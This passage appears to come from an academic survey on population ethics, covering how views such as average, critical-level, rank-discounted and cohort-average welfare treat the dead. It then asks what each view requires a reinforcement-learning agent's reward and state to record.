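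| at 20 | 20, then 40 | 130, then 267 |

On both views, adding the new people makes the history worse if the dead had a welfare level of 100 and better if they had a level of 20. Yet the new lives are the same in both cases, and the agent cannot help or harm the dead.

Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which the dead person is Euclid. A parent with welfare 6 has a disabled child whose welfare will be 0 without extra help. The parent can spend resources on helping this child, whose welfare will then be 5, or on having a second child, whose welfare will be 6. The family's average welfare is 5.5 if the parent helps the first child and 4 if the parent has the second. If Euclid is included with a welfare of 4, the averages are 5 and 4, so helping the first child still gives the higher average. But if Euclid's life was terrible, at −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and having the second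 child gives the higher average, as it does whenever Euclid's lifetime welfare is below −8.

The total view's ranking doesn't depend on Euclid's welfare, but it favours the second child by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. A critical-level view with a level above 1 doesn't depend on Euclid's welfare either, and it favours helping the first child. So this case counts against views whose rankings depend on Euclid's welfare, but it doesn't support the total view over other additive views.

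An agent might also ignore how well the dead lived but still care how many of them there were. Suppose a new life adds its full welfare if no more than three people have lived before it, and its welfare minus 9 otherwise. If Euclid is the only dead person, the second child is the fourth person ever to live. Having her scores 12 and helping the first child scores 11, leaving out Euclid's welfare, which is the same either way. If historians discover that Euclid had a twin brother, she is the fifth. Having her then scores 12 − 9 = 3, so the parent should help the first child instead. Blackorby and colleagues grant that someone who thinks the total number of people matters could defend this, but they would rather ignore the dead completely, partly because nobody knows how many there have been.

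### Ignoring whatever the agent cannot change

The objection is stronger if other civilisations have existed. Because rank-discounting leads to snobbery in large populations, a vast, blissful population that lived long ago in a distant galaxy would count against nearly every birth from now on. The obvious fix is for the agent to ignore any welfare it cannot change. This makes the theory less elegant, but some people would gladly accept that.

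For this patch to work, the agent has to leave the dead out of the ranking altogether. Setting their welfare to zero isn't enough, because a hundred people at zero still take up places in the rank order. With a factor of 0.9, all the lives at 100 that the agent could add would then raise the outcome's value by less than 0.03 in total, while a single life at −1 would lower it by a full point.

If the agent also leaves out living people whom it can't affect, its choice between two options can depend on a third that it doesn't take. Suppose Ann is alive with welfare 0, and an agent that ranks outcomes by average welfare can create either Bob at 60 or three people at 50 each. It can't affect Ann, so it leaves her out and creates Bob. Now suppose it has a third option, which is to create nobody and raise Ann to 1. Ann now counts, so the average is 30 with Bob and 37.5 with the three people, and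 the agent creates the three. A rule that leaves out only the dead avoids this problem, since no option can affect them.

### Why the past of the living has to count

A more radical way to ignore the past is to evaluate each period separately. Suppose an agent gets a reward in each period equal to the average welfare of the people alive at the time. If Ann and Bob both live for two periods, Ann has welfare 10 in each and Bob has welfare 4 in each. The agent could raise the second period's reward from 7 to 10 by painlessly killing Bob after the first.

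| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Sum of the period averages | Lifetime welfare | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob lives on | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 14 | 20 and 8 | 14 |
| Bob dies after period 1 | 10 and 4 | 10 | 17 | 20 and 4 | 12 |

The agent gains three points by killing Bob, although his second period would have been worth living and his death does not benefit Ann. If it ranks by average lifetime welfare instead, it has to remember that Bob existed, and it loses two points by killing him because the average still includes him and his life is worse.

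Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, argues that evaluating whole lives removes this objection to the average view. An early death can still raise someone's lifetime welfare if the rest of her life would be bad for her overall, but then it is plausible that dying sooner makes things better. Grill adds that welfare at a moment is an obscure idea, since it isn't clear, for example, which year's welfare should include the value of a friendship or an accomplishment.

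A critical level can cause the same trouble as averaging. Suppose the agent adds up how far each living person's welfare exceeds a critical level of 5 in each period. The second period then scores (10 − 5) + (4 − 5) = 4 with Bob and 5 without him, so the agent kills him. If it adds up welfare without subtracting a critical level, the second period scores 14 with Bob and 10 without him, so it lets him live. To protect everyone whose remaining periods are worth living, an agent that adds up scores period by period can't have a positive critical level for a period.

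### What consistency across periods implies

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Temporal Consistency*, study when evaluations made in particular periods can agree with a ranking of whole histories. They give each person a welfare level for every period in which she is alive, and consider two conditions:

- Full consistency: if two histories differ in only one period, their ranking doesn't depend on welfare in any other period.
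- Forward-looking consistency: if two histories have the same past, their ranking doesn't depend on past welfare, though it may depend on welfare in the present and the future.

Both conditions prevent the agent from killing Bob. But together with some standard axioms, each also implies the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, report that the agent must then add up lifetime welfare, possibly after rescaling it, with a critical level of zero. The forward-looking condition is weaker on its own, but the two are equivalent given the other axioms.

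Ignoring the past can constrain how an agent ranks populations of different sizes. Suppose the agent's ranking doesn't depend on the past, including who was alive in it, or on which person is which. Let lifetime welfare be the sum of a person's welfare in each period. Ann has welfare 4 in period 1. In period 2, either she lives on at 3, or she dies and Cara is born and lives at 3. If the agent prefers that Ann live in period 2, it must still prefer this when Cara was the one who lived in period 1. But then it prefers replacing Cara to letting her live on, so it treats Ann and Cara differently, which we assumed it doesn't. The same argument rules out preferring that Cara live in period 2, so the agent must be indifferent between one life at 7 and two lives at 4 and 3.

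Suppose that each of the ten people in world A lives for 100 years with a welfare of 1 per year, for a lifetime total of 100. By the same reasoning, applied to each year, the agent must be indifferent between A and a history in which ten new people replace the previous ten every year. That history contains 1,000 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. World Z contains 1,000 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 3, so it is better than this history and therefore better than A.

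An agent that ignores the past can't tell one long life from a series of short ones. Blackorby and colleagues conclude that we should abandon both conditions.

### Ignoring only the dead

*Independence of the Existence of the Dead* (2005), from the same book, proposes an alternative that lets the agent ignore people whose lives are over but not the pasts of those still alive. The condition in its title requires that if people whose lives are over each had the same lifetime welfare, birth date and length of life in two histories, their existence must not affect how those histories rank. A weaker condition, independence of the utilities of the dead, lets the agent ignore how well such people lived but not whether they existed.

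Living people's past welfare can still affect the agent's choices. Suppose the agent scores outcomes by adding up the square roots of people's lifetime welfare, and can give four more points of welfare to either Ann or Bob. If Ann has had 0 so far and Bob has had 96, giving the points to Ann raises the score by 2 and giving them to Bob raises it by about 0.2. The agent therefore needs to know how their lives have gone so far, but it no longer needs this information once both have died.

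The condition seems modest, but it becomes much stronger in combination with intertemporal strong Pareto. It compares histories at a time when some people are dead and everyone else is yet to be born, so it has no force on its own if generations always overlap, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) point out in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*. Intertemporal strong Pareto ranks two histories as equally good if the same people have the same lifetime welfare in both, whatever their birth dates and lengths of life. If someone is better off in one history and nobody is worse off, it ranks that history as better.

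These two conditions let the agent ignore everyone its choice doesn't affect, whether dead, alive or not yet born. Suppose it has to compare two histories, and a group of living strangers is equally well off in both. The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine delaying the births of everyone else until all the strangers have died, while keeping everybody's lifetime welfare the same. By strong Pareto, each history is exactly as good as before.
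2. The strangers are now dead before anyone else is born, so independence of the utilities of the dead allows the agent to change their welfare without changing how the histories rank.
3. Move the births back to their original dates. By strong Pareto, this makes no difference either.

The strangers' welfare therefore never affects the ranking. If the ranking also satisfies continuity and anonymity, and there are at least three people, the agent ranks histories with a fixed population by the sum of people's rescaled lifetime welfare.

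When populations vary, the agent also needs a critical level, the welfare level at which an added life leaves things exactly as good as before. Suppose that $\alpha$ is the critical level for some population $P$, so that $P$ is as good with Cara at $\alpha$ as without her, and let $Q$ be any other population. Since the agent ignores people it doesn't affect, it can add $Q$ to both sides of this comparison, so $P$ and $Q$ together are as good with Cara as without her. It can then remove $P$ from both sides, so $Q$ is also as good with Cara as without her. Every population therefore has the same critical level $\alpha$. To compare two populations of different sizes, the agent adds people at $\alpha$ to the smaller one until the sizes match.

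*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derives critical-level generalized utilitarianism from independence of the utilities of the dead. This general version of the critical-level view rescales welfare before subtracting the critical level.

Unlike the consistency conditions, the theorem allows a positive critical level. Without rescaling, letting Ann live on scores $7 - \alpha$, and replacing her with Cara scores $7 - 2\alpha$. An agent with a positive critical level therefore lets Ann live, and can also avoid the repugnant conclusion. Like any additive agent with a positive critical level, it still faces the sadistic conclusion.

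The theorem implies that anyone who accepts the other axioms and ignores the dead must also ignore distant strangers and future people whom the choice doesn't affect, and must rank histories by a sum. The average view and rank-discounting satisfy the other axioms but don't rank histories by a sum, so an agent who follows either one can't ignore the dead.

### Discounting by date of birth

The theorem also rules out giving people less weight the later they are born. Suppose a life that starts in period 1 gets full weight, and each period's delay halves the weight. If Ann is born in period 2 and has welfare 10, her life counts for 5. If she is born in period 1 and has welfare 9, it counts for 9. The earlier birth therefore counts as an improvement, although Ann is worse off and nobody else gains. A case like this arises whenever birth dates affect the ranking, because a change of date that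 counts as an improvement would still count as one with a small enough loss of welfare.

One might object that Ann couldn't have been born at another time, because a child born much later would be someone else. Blackorby and colleagues answer that the length of a pregnancy varies, so a person's birth date could have differed by some weeks, which is enough for their results. Anyone who still thinks birth dates are fixed can instead use an axiom under which two populations of the same size are equally good if they have the same list of welfare levels.

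Discounting doesn't always protect the present generation from having to make huge sacrifices for a long future, although this is a common argument for it. Suppose there are three generations of one person each. One policy gives them 28, 4 and 44 units of welfare, and another gives each of them 24. Without discounting, the first policy wins by 76 to 72. If each generation has half the weight of the one before, the first policy scores 28 + 2 + 11 = 41 and the second scores 24 + 12 + 6 = 42. The discounting agent chooses the second, which leaves the present generation with 24 instead of 28. Blackorby and colleagues suggest keeping the ranking undiscounted and guaranteeing the present generation a minimum level of welfare as a separate constraint.

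### Killing and replacement

Counting lifetime welfare gives the agent a reason not to kill Bob when nobody takes his place, but that reason may not be enough when somebody does. Suppose each of the ten people in world A has had 60 points of welfare so far and has 40 to come. The agent could kill them painlessly and create ten others. The table shows how much welfare the newcomers would need for this to make the history better.

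| How the agent ranks histories | Each newcomer must live at more than |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | 40 |
| Critical level of 5 | 45 |
| Average welfare, if nobody else has lived | 140 |
| Average welfare, if 1,000 others have lived and died at 20 | about 61 |

On the total view, the agent should kill everyone now alive if their successors would have even slightly more welfare than the living have left. The average view gives the living much more protection if nobody lived before them, but most of that protection disappears if many people lived badly in the past. This is perhaps the most disturbing form of the objection about Egyptians, because an archaeological discovery could lead the agent to favour a massacre.

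Someone who accepts the total view can reply that such killing would nearly always backfire. People would be terrified and fight back, and nobody would cooperate with an agent known to be willing to do it. So an agent that cares about total welfare has good reason to bind itself in advance never to try. This reply is strong for an agent that needs other people's trust, but weaker for one so powerful that nobody could resist it. The case against killing would then rest on speculation, for example about how powerful beings elsewhere might respond. The reply also doesn't change the ranking, since a successful replacement would still count as an improvement.

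Subtracting a fixed penalty for every death instead leads back to the critical-level view, because everyone who lives eventually dies, so in a complete history a penalty on every death is also a penalty on every life. A penalty of 30 protects the ten people unless the newcomers would have welfare above 70, but it also makes creating a happy person with welfare of 29 a loss. To discourage killing without discouraging births, the ranking must depend on how lives end. Lifetime welfare doesn't reflect this, unless being killed is itself bad for a person beyond the years it takes away.

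Giving weight only to people who already exist doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent is neutral about creating happy people, it may create a newcomer whose life will be worth 1 point. Once he exists, he counts as much as anyone else. Suppose the agent can then kill Ann, who has 40 points to come, and use her resources to give the newcomer 41 more. It will do so, because this is a trade between two existing people that raises total welfare by 1 point. The agent has then replaced Ann in two steps, although it would have refused to do so in one.

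### Adding up the averages of birth cohorts

Grill proposes a way to keep averages while ignoring ancient history. He doesn't think it matters how many people live at a given time, as long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives. What matters to him is that people at each time live well and that humanity continues. His formula takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year and adds up these averages:

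$$V = \sum_{t} a_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t} w_i$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of people born in year $t$. If the only people born next year are ten people with welfare 60, they add their average, 60, to the score, whether earlier generations had welfare 100 or 20. The averages for ancient Egypt are the same in every history the agent could bring about, so they do not affect its ranking of those histories.

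Lives have to count in the year of birth, because the alternatives favour early deaths. Suppose each life counts in every year it lasts, and we add up each year's average lifetime welfare. Two people are born in the same year. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other can live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in every year, and the sum is 80 × 70 = 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the next 10, and the sum is 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730, so her early death counts as an improvement. Counting lives in the year they end causes a similar problem, because an early death can move a life into another year's average.

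Years without births need special treatment. Suppose a hundred people are born in year 1, none in year 2 and a hundred in year 3. Delaying one birth by moments, from the end of year 1 to the start of year 2, would make that person's welfare the average for year 2 and so add all of it to the score. Grill therefore suggests replacing each year's average with an average over the 31 years centred on it.

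Summing over time also gives value to humanity's survival and leads to a new form of the repugnant conclusion. Five million years in which everyone has a welfare level of 1,000 are only as good as five billion years in which everyone has a welfare level of 1. Grill is inclined to accept this, because he finds it easier to value a long existence for humanity than a large population. Those who disagree could give extra weight to high averages.

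Tarsney and colleagues report that macroeconomists and climate economists often use sums like these, partly for convenience. They argue that the formula avoids only the literal version of the objection about Egyptians. It could still make it bad for an ancient Mesoamerican woman to have a child whose life would be worth living, if Egyptians born in the same year as the child were living very well, even though she had no way to communicate with Egypt. If other animals count, a couple today might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when the cicadas hatch, since their child would then have less effect on the average. Being born in the same year doesn't seem enough to make one life relevant to the value of another.

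Grill's view faces a further difficulty if there are distant aliens. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which of two sufficiently distant births came first. They would therefore sort the same lives into different cohorts and could rank the same histories differently. To avoid this, Grill would have to say that one observer's division of time is the right one for ethics.

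The most damaging objection involves only three people.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy | born in period 2, lives at 11 | born in period 2, lives at 10 |
| Jan | born in period 1, lives at 21 | born in period 2, lives at 20 |
| Kit | born in period 1, lives at 31 | born in period 1, lives at 30 |
| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

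Grill's formula ranks the second history higher, even though all three people are worse off in it. Delaying Jan's birth raises both averages, because she is worse off than Kit and better off than Ivy. Neither the total view nor the average view ranks the second history higher. If Jan couldn't have been born later, the second history contains a different person in her place. The ranking is hardly easier to accept in that case, because that person is worse off than Jan, and Kit and Ivy are still worse off than in the first history.

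The theorem about the dead explains why a case like this had to exist. In its simple form, Grill's formula is continuous, anonymous and independent of the utilities of the dead, because people who died before anyone else was born belong to separate cohorts. But it isn't a sum with one term for each person, which the theorem's axioms together require, so it must violate the remaining axiom, intertemporal strong Pareto. Grill accepts that birth dates can matter. He thinks it is better for every generation to contain mostly good lives than for all the bad lives to fall in one tragic epoch. That may justify some sensitivity to timing, but not a preference for a history in which everyone is worse off.

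Grill wants to use averages only for future lives that are worth living. He finds it plausible that a benefit to someone born in 2207 is worth half as much if twice as many people turn out to be born that year. He doesn't accept this for people who are already alive, whose welfare he thinks matters in its own right. If a thousand people will be born in 2207, giving one of them ten more points of welfare adds only 0.01 to the average for that year. Once she is born, the same benefit may count for the full ten points, so the agent's priorities would change even though her life is going exactly as expected.

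## Whether a reward at each time step can express these rankings

An agent that ranks histories by average or rank-discounted welfare must take the dead into account. A standard reinforcement learning agent's rewards depend only on the latest transition and its choices depend only on the current state, so it ignores everything that the state leaves out. A designer who wants such an agent to follow one of these rankings must either find a reward function that expresses it or put more of the past into the state.

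### The reward hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that a suitable reward function exists for any goal. Richard Sutton made this assumption explicit in his reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

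The answer depends on what counts as expressing a goal. A weak standard requires only that the reward make some desired policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this is easy for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because the reward can be +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But a designer must already know what the agent should do in every state to write that reward, so this method doesn't help someone who knows only which histories are better.

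Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter definition, under which a reward expresses a task if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect policies.

### What expected utility leaves out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give one number for each whole history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask what else has to hold before numbers for single transitions can produce it. Their memorylessness axiom concerns a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in state $s$, and two lotteries $L$ and $M$ over what happens from $s$ onward:

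$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M$$

The agent can then compare futures without knowing how it reached $s$. By this axiom, its preferences between futures are the same after a transition $t$ as they would be without it. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit, so putting $t$ in front of a future can only shift and stretch the utility scale:

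$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0$$

Here $r(t)$ is a reward and $m(t)$ is a multiplier on everything that comes later. Memorylessness alone therefore doesn't lead to a plain sum of rewards.

One of the bounded utility functions for total welfare has this form. Let $u = 1 - e^{-S/1000}$, where $S$ is the sum of lifetime welfare. A new life at $w$ has the reward $1 - e^{-w/1000}$ and the multiplier $e^{-w/1000}$. For example, a life at 100 has a reward of about 0.095 and reduces the value of everything later by about 9.5%. This agent is averse to risk in total welfare but doesn't need to remember the total.

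To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to an axiom they call additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss between two histories. If some transition must come before one of them, the agent shouldn't care which. Suppose heads leads to a life at 1,000, tails leads to nobody, and the agent can add another life at 1,000 on either side. The exponential agent does care, and adds the life on tails to guarantee a total of 1,000, while an agent with a plain sum of rewards is indifferent. An undiscounted sum of welfare rewards therefore makes the agent risk-neutral about the total.

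Bowling and colleagues use a more general axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it says that for any two lotteries $A$ and $B$ over what follows a transition $t$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary between transitions, can represent preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A constant discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives the usual discounting, and $\gamma = 1$ gives a plain sum. The exponential agent satisfies the axiom if all lives are worth living, but a life at −100 would need a multiplier of about 1.105, above the limit of 1.

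The average view violates even memorylessness. Creating a person with welfare 50 made the history worse if the people of world A had already lived, but better if the people of world Z had. No positive multipliers can produce both rankings.

The memorylessness axiom applies only to trajectories that end in the same state, so what it rules out depends on how much the state contains. If the state includes how many people have lived and how well, the two pasts in this example lead to different states, and the agent may treat them differently. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the starting and final states matter. Utility is then the change in some function $\phi$ of the state, $u(\tau) = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$. They contrast chess, where only the final position counts, with gymnastics, where the whole performance does. Social value satisfies even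 path-obliviousness if the final state records enough about everyone who has lived, although it seems more like gymnastics.

### Two people and two units

The basic difficulty already arises with two people. An agent gives one unit of welfare to Ann or Bob, and then does so again. It should prefer that each of them end up with one unit. Its state is the same both times, and it gets a reward of $a$ for giving a unit to Ann and $b$ for giving one to Bob. If Ann got the first unit, Bob should get the next, and if Bob got the first, Ann should get the next:

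$$a + b > a + a \;\Rightarrow\; b > a, \qquad b + a > b + b \;\Rightarrow\; a > b$$

No Markov reward can express these rankings, because each of the two rewards would have to exceed the other. Discounting the second reward doesn't remove the contradiction, since it shrinks both sides of each comparison equally.

Adding a clock to the state allows different rewards at the two steps, but the same argument then applies to the rewards for the second step. A designer could use the clock to reward giving to Ann first and Bob second, which makes an equal division optimal. But giving to Bob first and Ann second then ranks last of the four possible plans, although it is just as good as giving to Ann first and Bob second.

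The clock doesn't help when chance decides who gets the first unit. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which chance gives a unit to one of $n$ people and the agent must then give a unit to everyone but one. The score is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of what people receive, which is zero if anybody gets nothing. An agent that remembers who got the first unit leaves that person out and always scores 1, but one that sees only the current state leaves out the right person with probability $1/n$, so its expected score with ten people is 0.1.

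Tossing a coin for each unit gives Ann and Bob one unit each in expectation, but half the time one of them gets both. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, would accept this policy because they apply the welfare function to each person's expected amount. Fan and colleagues apply it to the results and then take the expectation, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair every time the agent carries it out.

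A Markov reward still fails if we judge policies by each person's expected return. If $a = b$, the coin toss is optimal, but so is giving everything to Ann. Judging policies this way can also require memory. In one of Cousins and colleagues' examples, one of two people may get a head start, and the agent then chooses forever which of them to give each unit to. To equalise their expected returns with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should favour neither if they started level, but should give each later unit to someone with a one-unit head start only about 44% of the time. The agent is in the same state either way, so it must remember where it began.

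### What one reward can combine

Abel and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that there are orderings of policies that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues find part of this work unsatisfying because, in some of its examples, the agent could achieve its goal only through outcomes that can't occur.

Skalse and Abate's main theorem is harder to set aside. Suppose that each of $k$ people has a reward function $R_i$, all with the same discount factor, and that a rule ranks policies by the $k$ expected returns. If a single Markov reward can express the rule, then a weighted sum of the individual rewards can too:

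$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Harsanyi's theorem also leads to a weighted sum, but it covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Here there may be infinitely many histories, and only the lotteries that some policy can produce in the given environment matter, so the result needs its own proof. Hosoya could avoid Harsanyi's weighted sum by denying Pareto indifference, but a designer who ranks policies by people's expected returns and insists on a single Markov reward has to use a weighted sum, whether or not they accept Harsanyi's axioms.

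The theorem rules out several rules that are otherwise easy to state:

- Ranking policies by the return of whoever is worst off fails, unless the same person is worst off under every policy.
- Giving one person's return strict priority over another's fails, unless their interests always coincide or always conflict, or one of them has nothing at stake.
- Counting how many people reach a given threshold fails if the choice of policy affects whether anyone reaches it.
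- Maximising one return subject to a minimum for another fails, unless the minimum is always met or never exceeded, or the two returns rank all policies alike.

Blackorby and colleagues' guaranteed minimum for the present generation has this last form, so a designer can't express it in a single reward and has to keep it as a separate constraint.

Skalse and Abate extend their negative results to risk and to modal tasks, in which success depends partly on what the agent could have done. On risk, they show that no Markov reward can express the ranking given by a curved function of the return, so the exponential agent's multiplier isn't available within the usual fixed discounting. They also prove that Markov rewards typically can't express modal tasks, such as always being *able* to return to the starting state. Harm-based person-affecting views seem to be modal in this sense, because they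 compare each life with the best life the person could have had.

### Putting the past into the state

The remedy is to add people's accumulated welfare to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace the state $s$ with the pair $(s, \mathbf{W})$, where the vector $\mathbf{W}$ lists what each person has received so far. If $\mathbf{x}$ is what they receive in the current step and $V$ is the social value function, the new reward is

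$$\tilde r = V(\mathbf{W} + \mathbf{x}) - V(\mathbf{W})$$

The changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, as with the change-in-utility reward of Bowling and colleagues. Unlike that reward, this one requires only a summary of the past, which is now part of the state, so it is a Markov reward.

For Ann and Bob, let $V$ be the sum of the square roots of their welfare, and let the reward at each time step be the increase in $V$. The first unit of welfare gives a reward of 1 whoever gets it. The second gives 1 if it goes to the other person, but only about 0.41 if it goes to the same one. The two equal plans therefore total 2 and the two unequal plans about 1.41, so the equal plans rank higher, as they should.

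Siddique and colleagues aim to maximise the welfare function of people's expected returns, and they say that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness. But their rewards add up to the welfare of what people actually receive, so their theorem gives expected welfare instead. The two aims differ if a coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets both of two units. Each expects one unit, so if welfare is what the worst-off person gets, the welfare of their expected returns is 1. But one of them always gets nothing, so expected welfare is 0, and so is the agent's total augmented reward.

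The agent has to see the record, whoever keeps it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards an outside observer supplies. If only the observer knows who got the first unit, the rewards are correct, but the agent can't tell whether it is Ann's turn or Bob's, so it can do no better than toss a coin for each unit.

The rewards must also be undiscounted. Suppose an agent with the average view will see two people born, one with welfare 100 and the other with welfare 0. The average ends at 50 in either order. If the happy person comes first, the rewards are 100 and −50. If the other comes first, they are 0 and 50 (counting the empty history as 0). With a discount factor of 0.9 per birth, the sums are 55 and 45, so the agent prefers that the happy person be born first. Discounting makes the agent care about the average along the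 way as well as at the end. Siddique and colleagues show how to handle welfare that counts for less at later dates by adding the current discount to the state, but the agent must still add up the changes in value without discounting them.

### What each view has to store

The social value function determines how much of the past the state must include. We assume that a person's lifetime welfare is the sum of their welfare in each period, and that the ordinary state records who is alive and their current welfare.

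On the total view, the reward is the current welfare of everyone alive, and the agent needs no record. With a critical level, the agent must also subtract that level from the reward once for each birth. Subtracting an amount for each living person in every period gave the agent a reason to kill Bob, but ending his life can't undo a subtraction made at his birth. This method also requires undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a century at a welfare of 1 per year is worth only about 63.4 at birth, so an agent with a critical level of 65 would refuse to create that life even though its lifetime welfare is 100.

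Now let social value be the sum of a concave function $g$ of lifetime welfare, with $g(0) = 0$ and a critical level $c$. If $W_i$ is what person $i$ has had so far, $x_i$ is their welfare in the current period and $b$ is the number of births, the reward is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{alive}} \big[g(W_i + x_i) - g(W_i)\big] - b\,g(c)$$

The agent needs a separate total for each living person. After someone dies, the formula no longer uses their total, so the agent can delete it. This is what one would expect of a view that satisfies independence of the existence of the dead.

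Under the average view, the agent must store two numbers, the count $N$ of everyone ever born and the sum $S$ of their welfare. The reward is the change in $S/N$. (What reinforcement learning calls average reward is an average over time steps, not people.) An agent that stored only the average could tell whether one more life improves the history, but couldn't compare additions of different sizes. For example, when unaffected people had an average welfare of zero, the agent preferred adding Z to adding A only if there were more than 485 unaffected people. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove the corresponding point for averages over time, which an agent can't update without knowing how many steps they cover. But if a great many people have already lived, the average view nearly matches a critical-level view, and the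 agent can subtract the average from the reward at each birth.

The simple form of Grill's sum of cohort averages always divides a person's welfare by the number of people born in the same year, so the agent only needs to remember the sizes of cohorts that still have living members.

To apply rank-discounting, an agent must know each person's lifetime welfare total for everyone who has ever lived, and no shorter summary is enough. Suppose the agent can add one person at any welfare level. If $k$ other people are below her, a small increase in her welfare has weight $\beta^k$. This weight drops as her welfare rises past the level of each person who has lived, so two pasts with different lists of levels lead the agent to choose differently between some gambles over her welfare.

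For example, suppose the factor is 0.5. A group of people at 10, 40 and 50 has a total of 100 and a score of 42.5, and so does a group at 15, 25 and 60. Adding someone at 32 lowers the first group's score to 42.25 but raises the second group's to 43. An agent that had stored only the number of people, their total and the score couldn't tell whether to create her.

| Social value function | Record of the past | Reward at each step |
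|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | none | current welfare of the living |
| Total above a critical level | none | the same, minus the critical level for each birth |
| Bounded function of the total | the total so far | change in the function |
| Concave function of each lifetime | each living person's total so far | change in the sum over the living, minus a charge for each birth |
| Average, or average times a function of numbers | how many people were ever born, and their total welfare | change in the score |
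| Sum of cohort averages | the size of each cohort with living members | current welfare of the living, each divided by the size of their cohort |
| Sakamoto's formula | how many were ever born, a sum and a product for the dead, and each living person's total | change in the score |
| Rank-discounted welfare | the lifetime total of everyone who ever lived | change in the score |

A range of critical levels can't be included in the table because it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, while any single sum of rewards ranks every pair. With a range from 0 to 5, the agent needs two rewards, one that subtracts nothing when a person is born and one that subtracts 5, as well as its record of the options it has turned down.

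Some of these records can grow without limit. A reward machine, one of the 17 ways of stating objectives that Subramani and colleagues compare, switches between reward functions according to a finite set of internal states. Three states are enough for Ann and Bob: nobody has a unit yet, Ann has one, or Bob has one. But a finite set of states cannot track a count of births that has no upper limit.

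An agent could approximate rank-discounting by counting only the worst-off lives. With a discount factor of 0.9 and every life scored between 0 and 100, counting the worst-off 200 gives a total within a millionth of the exact score. But if those 200 people are all dead and everyone alive is better off than they were, nothing that happens to the living changes the approximate score. The exact score still ranks the agent's options, but their scores differ by less than a millionth, which a learning algorithm would struggle to detect.

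### Learning with a record

The best policy can be hard to find even when the agent keeps the right record. Fan and colleagues prove that approximating the highest possible Nash welfare beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. This holds even in an environment without chance, where the agent gives one of $m$ indivisible items to one of $n$ people at each step. Finding a good policy there amounts to finding a good division of the items.

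They therefore use a heuristic. For every state and action, their agent learns a list of what each person can expect to receive later. It adds this to what each person has already received and takes the action whose combined list has the highest welfare. They tested it over 50 runs in two grid worlds. In one, a taxi serves several routes but can carry only one passenger at a time, and each route counts as a person. In the other, the agent gathers gold, gems and swords, and each of these resources counts as a person.

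The agent with memory reached the highest average Nash welfare in both worlds, ahead of an agent that used the same learned table but ignored what people had already received. The best weighted sum of rewards did worst in the taxi world, where no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. A policy that served each route in turn for 227 steps came close to the agent with memory there, but a similar policy did poorly at gathering resources. Learning also slowed as the number of routes grew.

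Fan and colleagues' proof that the learned table converges assumes that nearly equal tables lead to nearly equal updates, which is not always true. Suppose one action will give two people 4 and 1, and another will give them 1 and 4. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent's choice between these actions, which moves each person's estimate by 3. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

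Kumar and Yeoh test what happens as the record grows. Their agent repeatedly divides two items among ten people, two of whom always value the items highly. Nine-tenths of the reward's weight is on the change in a welfare function, either Nash welfare or the level of the worst-off person, and the rest is on the total value of the items handed out. The agent observes each person's accumulated welfare, but multiplies it at every step by a factor $\gamma_p$, so that

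$$W_i \leftarrow \gamma_p W_i + x_i$$

With $\gamma_p = 1$ the record includes every step so far, and with $\gamma_p = 0$ it includes only the current step. If nobody can gain more than 1 per step, the record can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps with $\gamma_p = 1$, but it never exceeds 100 with $\gamma_p = 0.99$.

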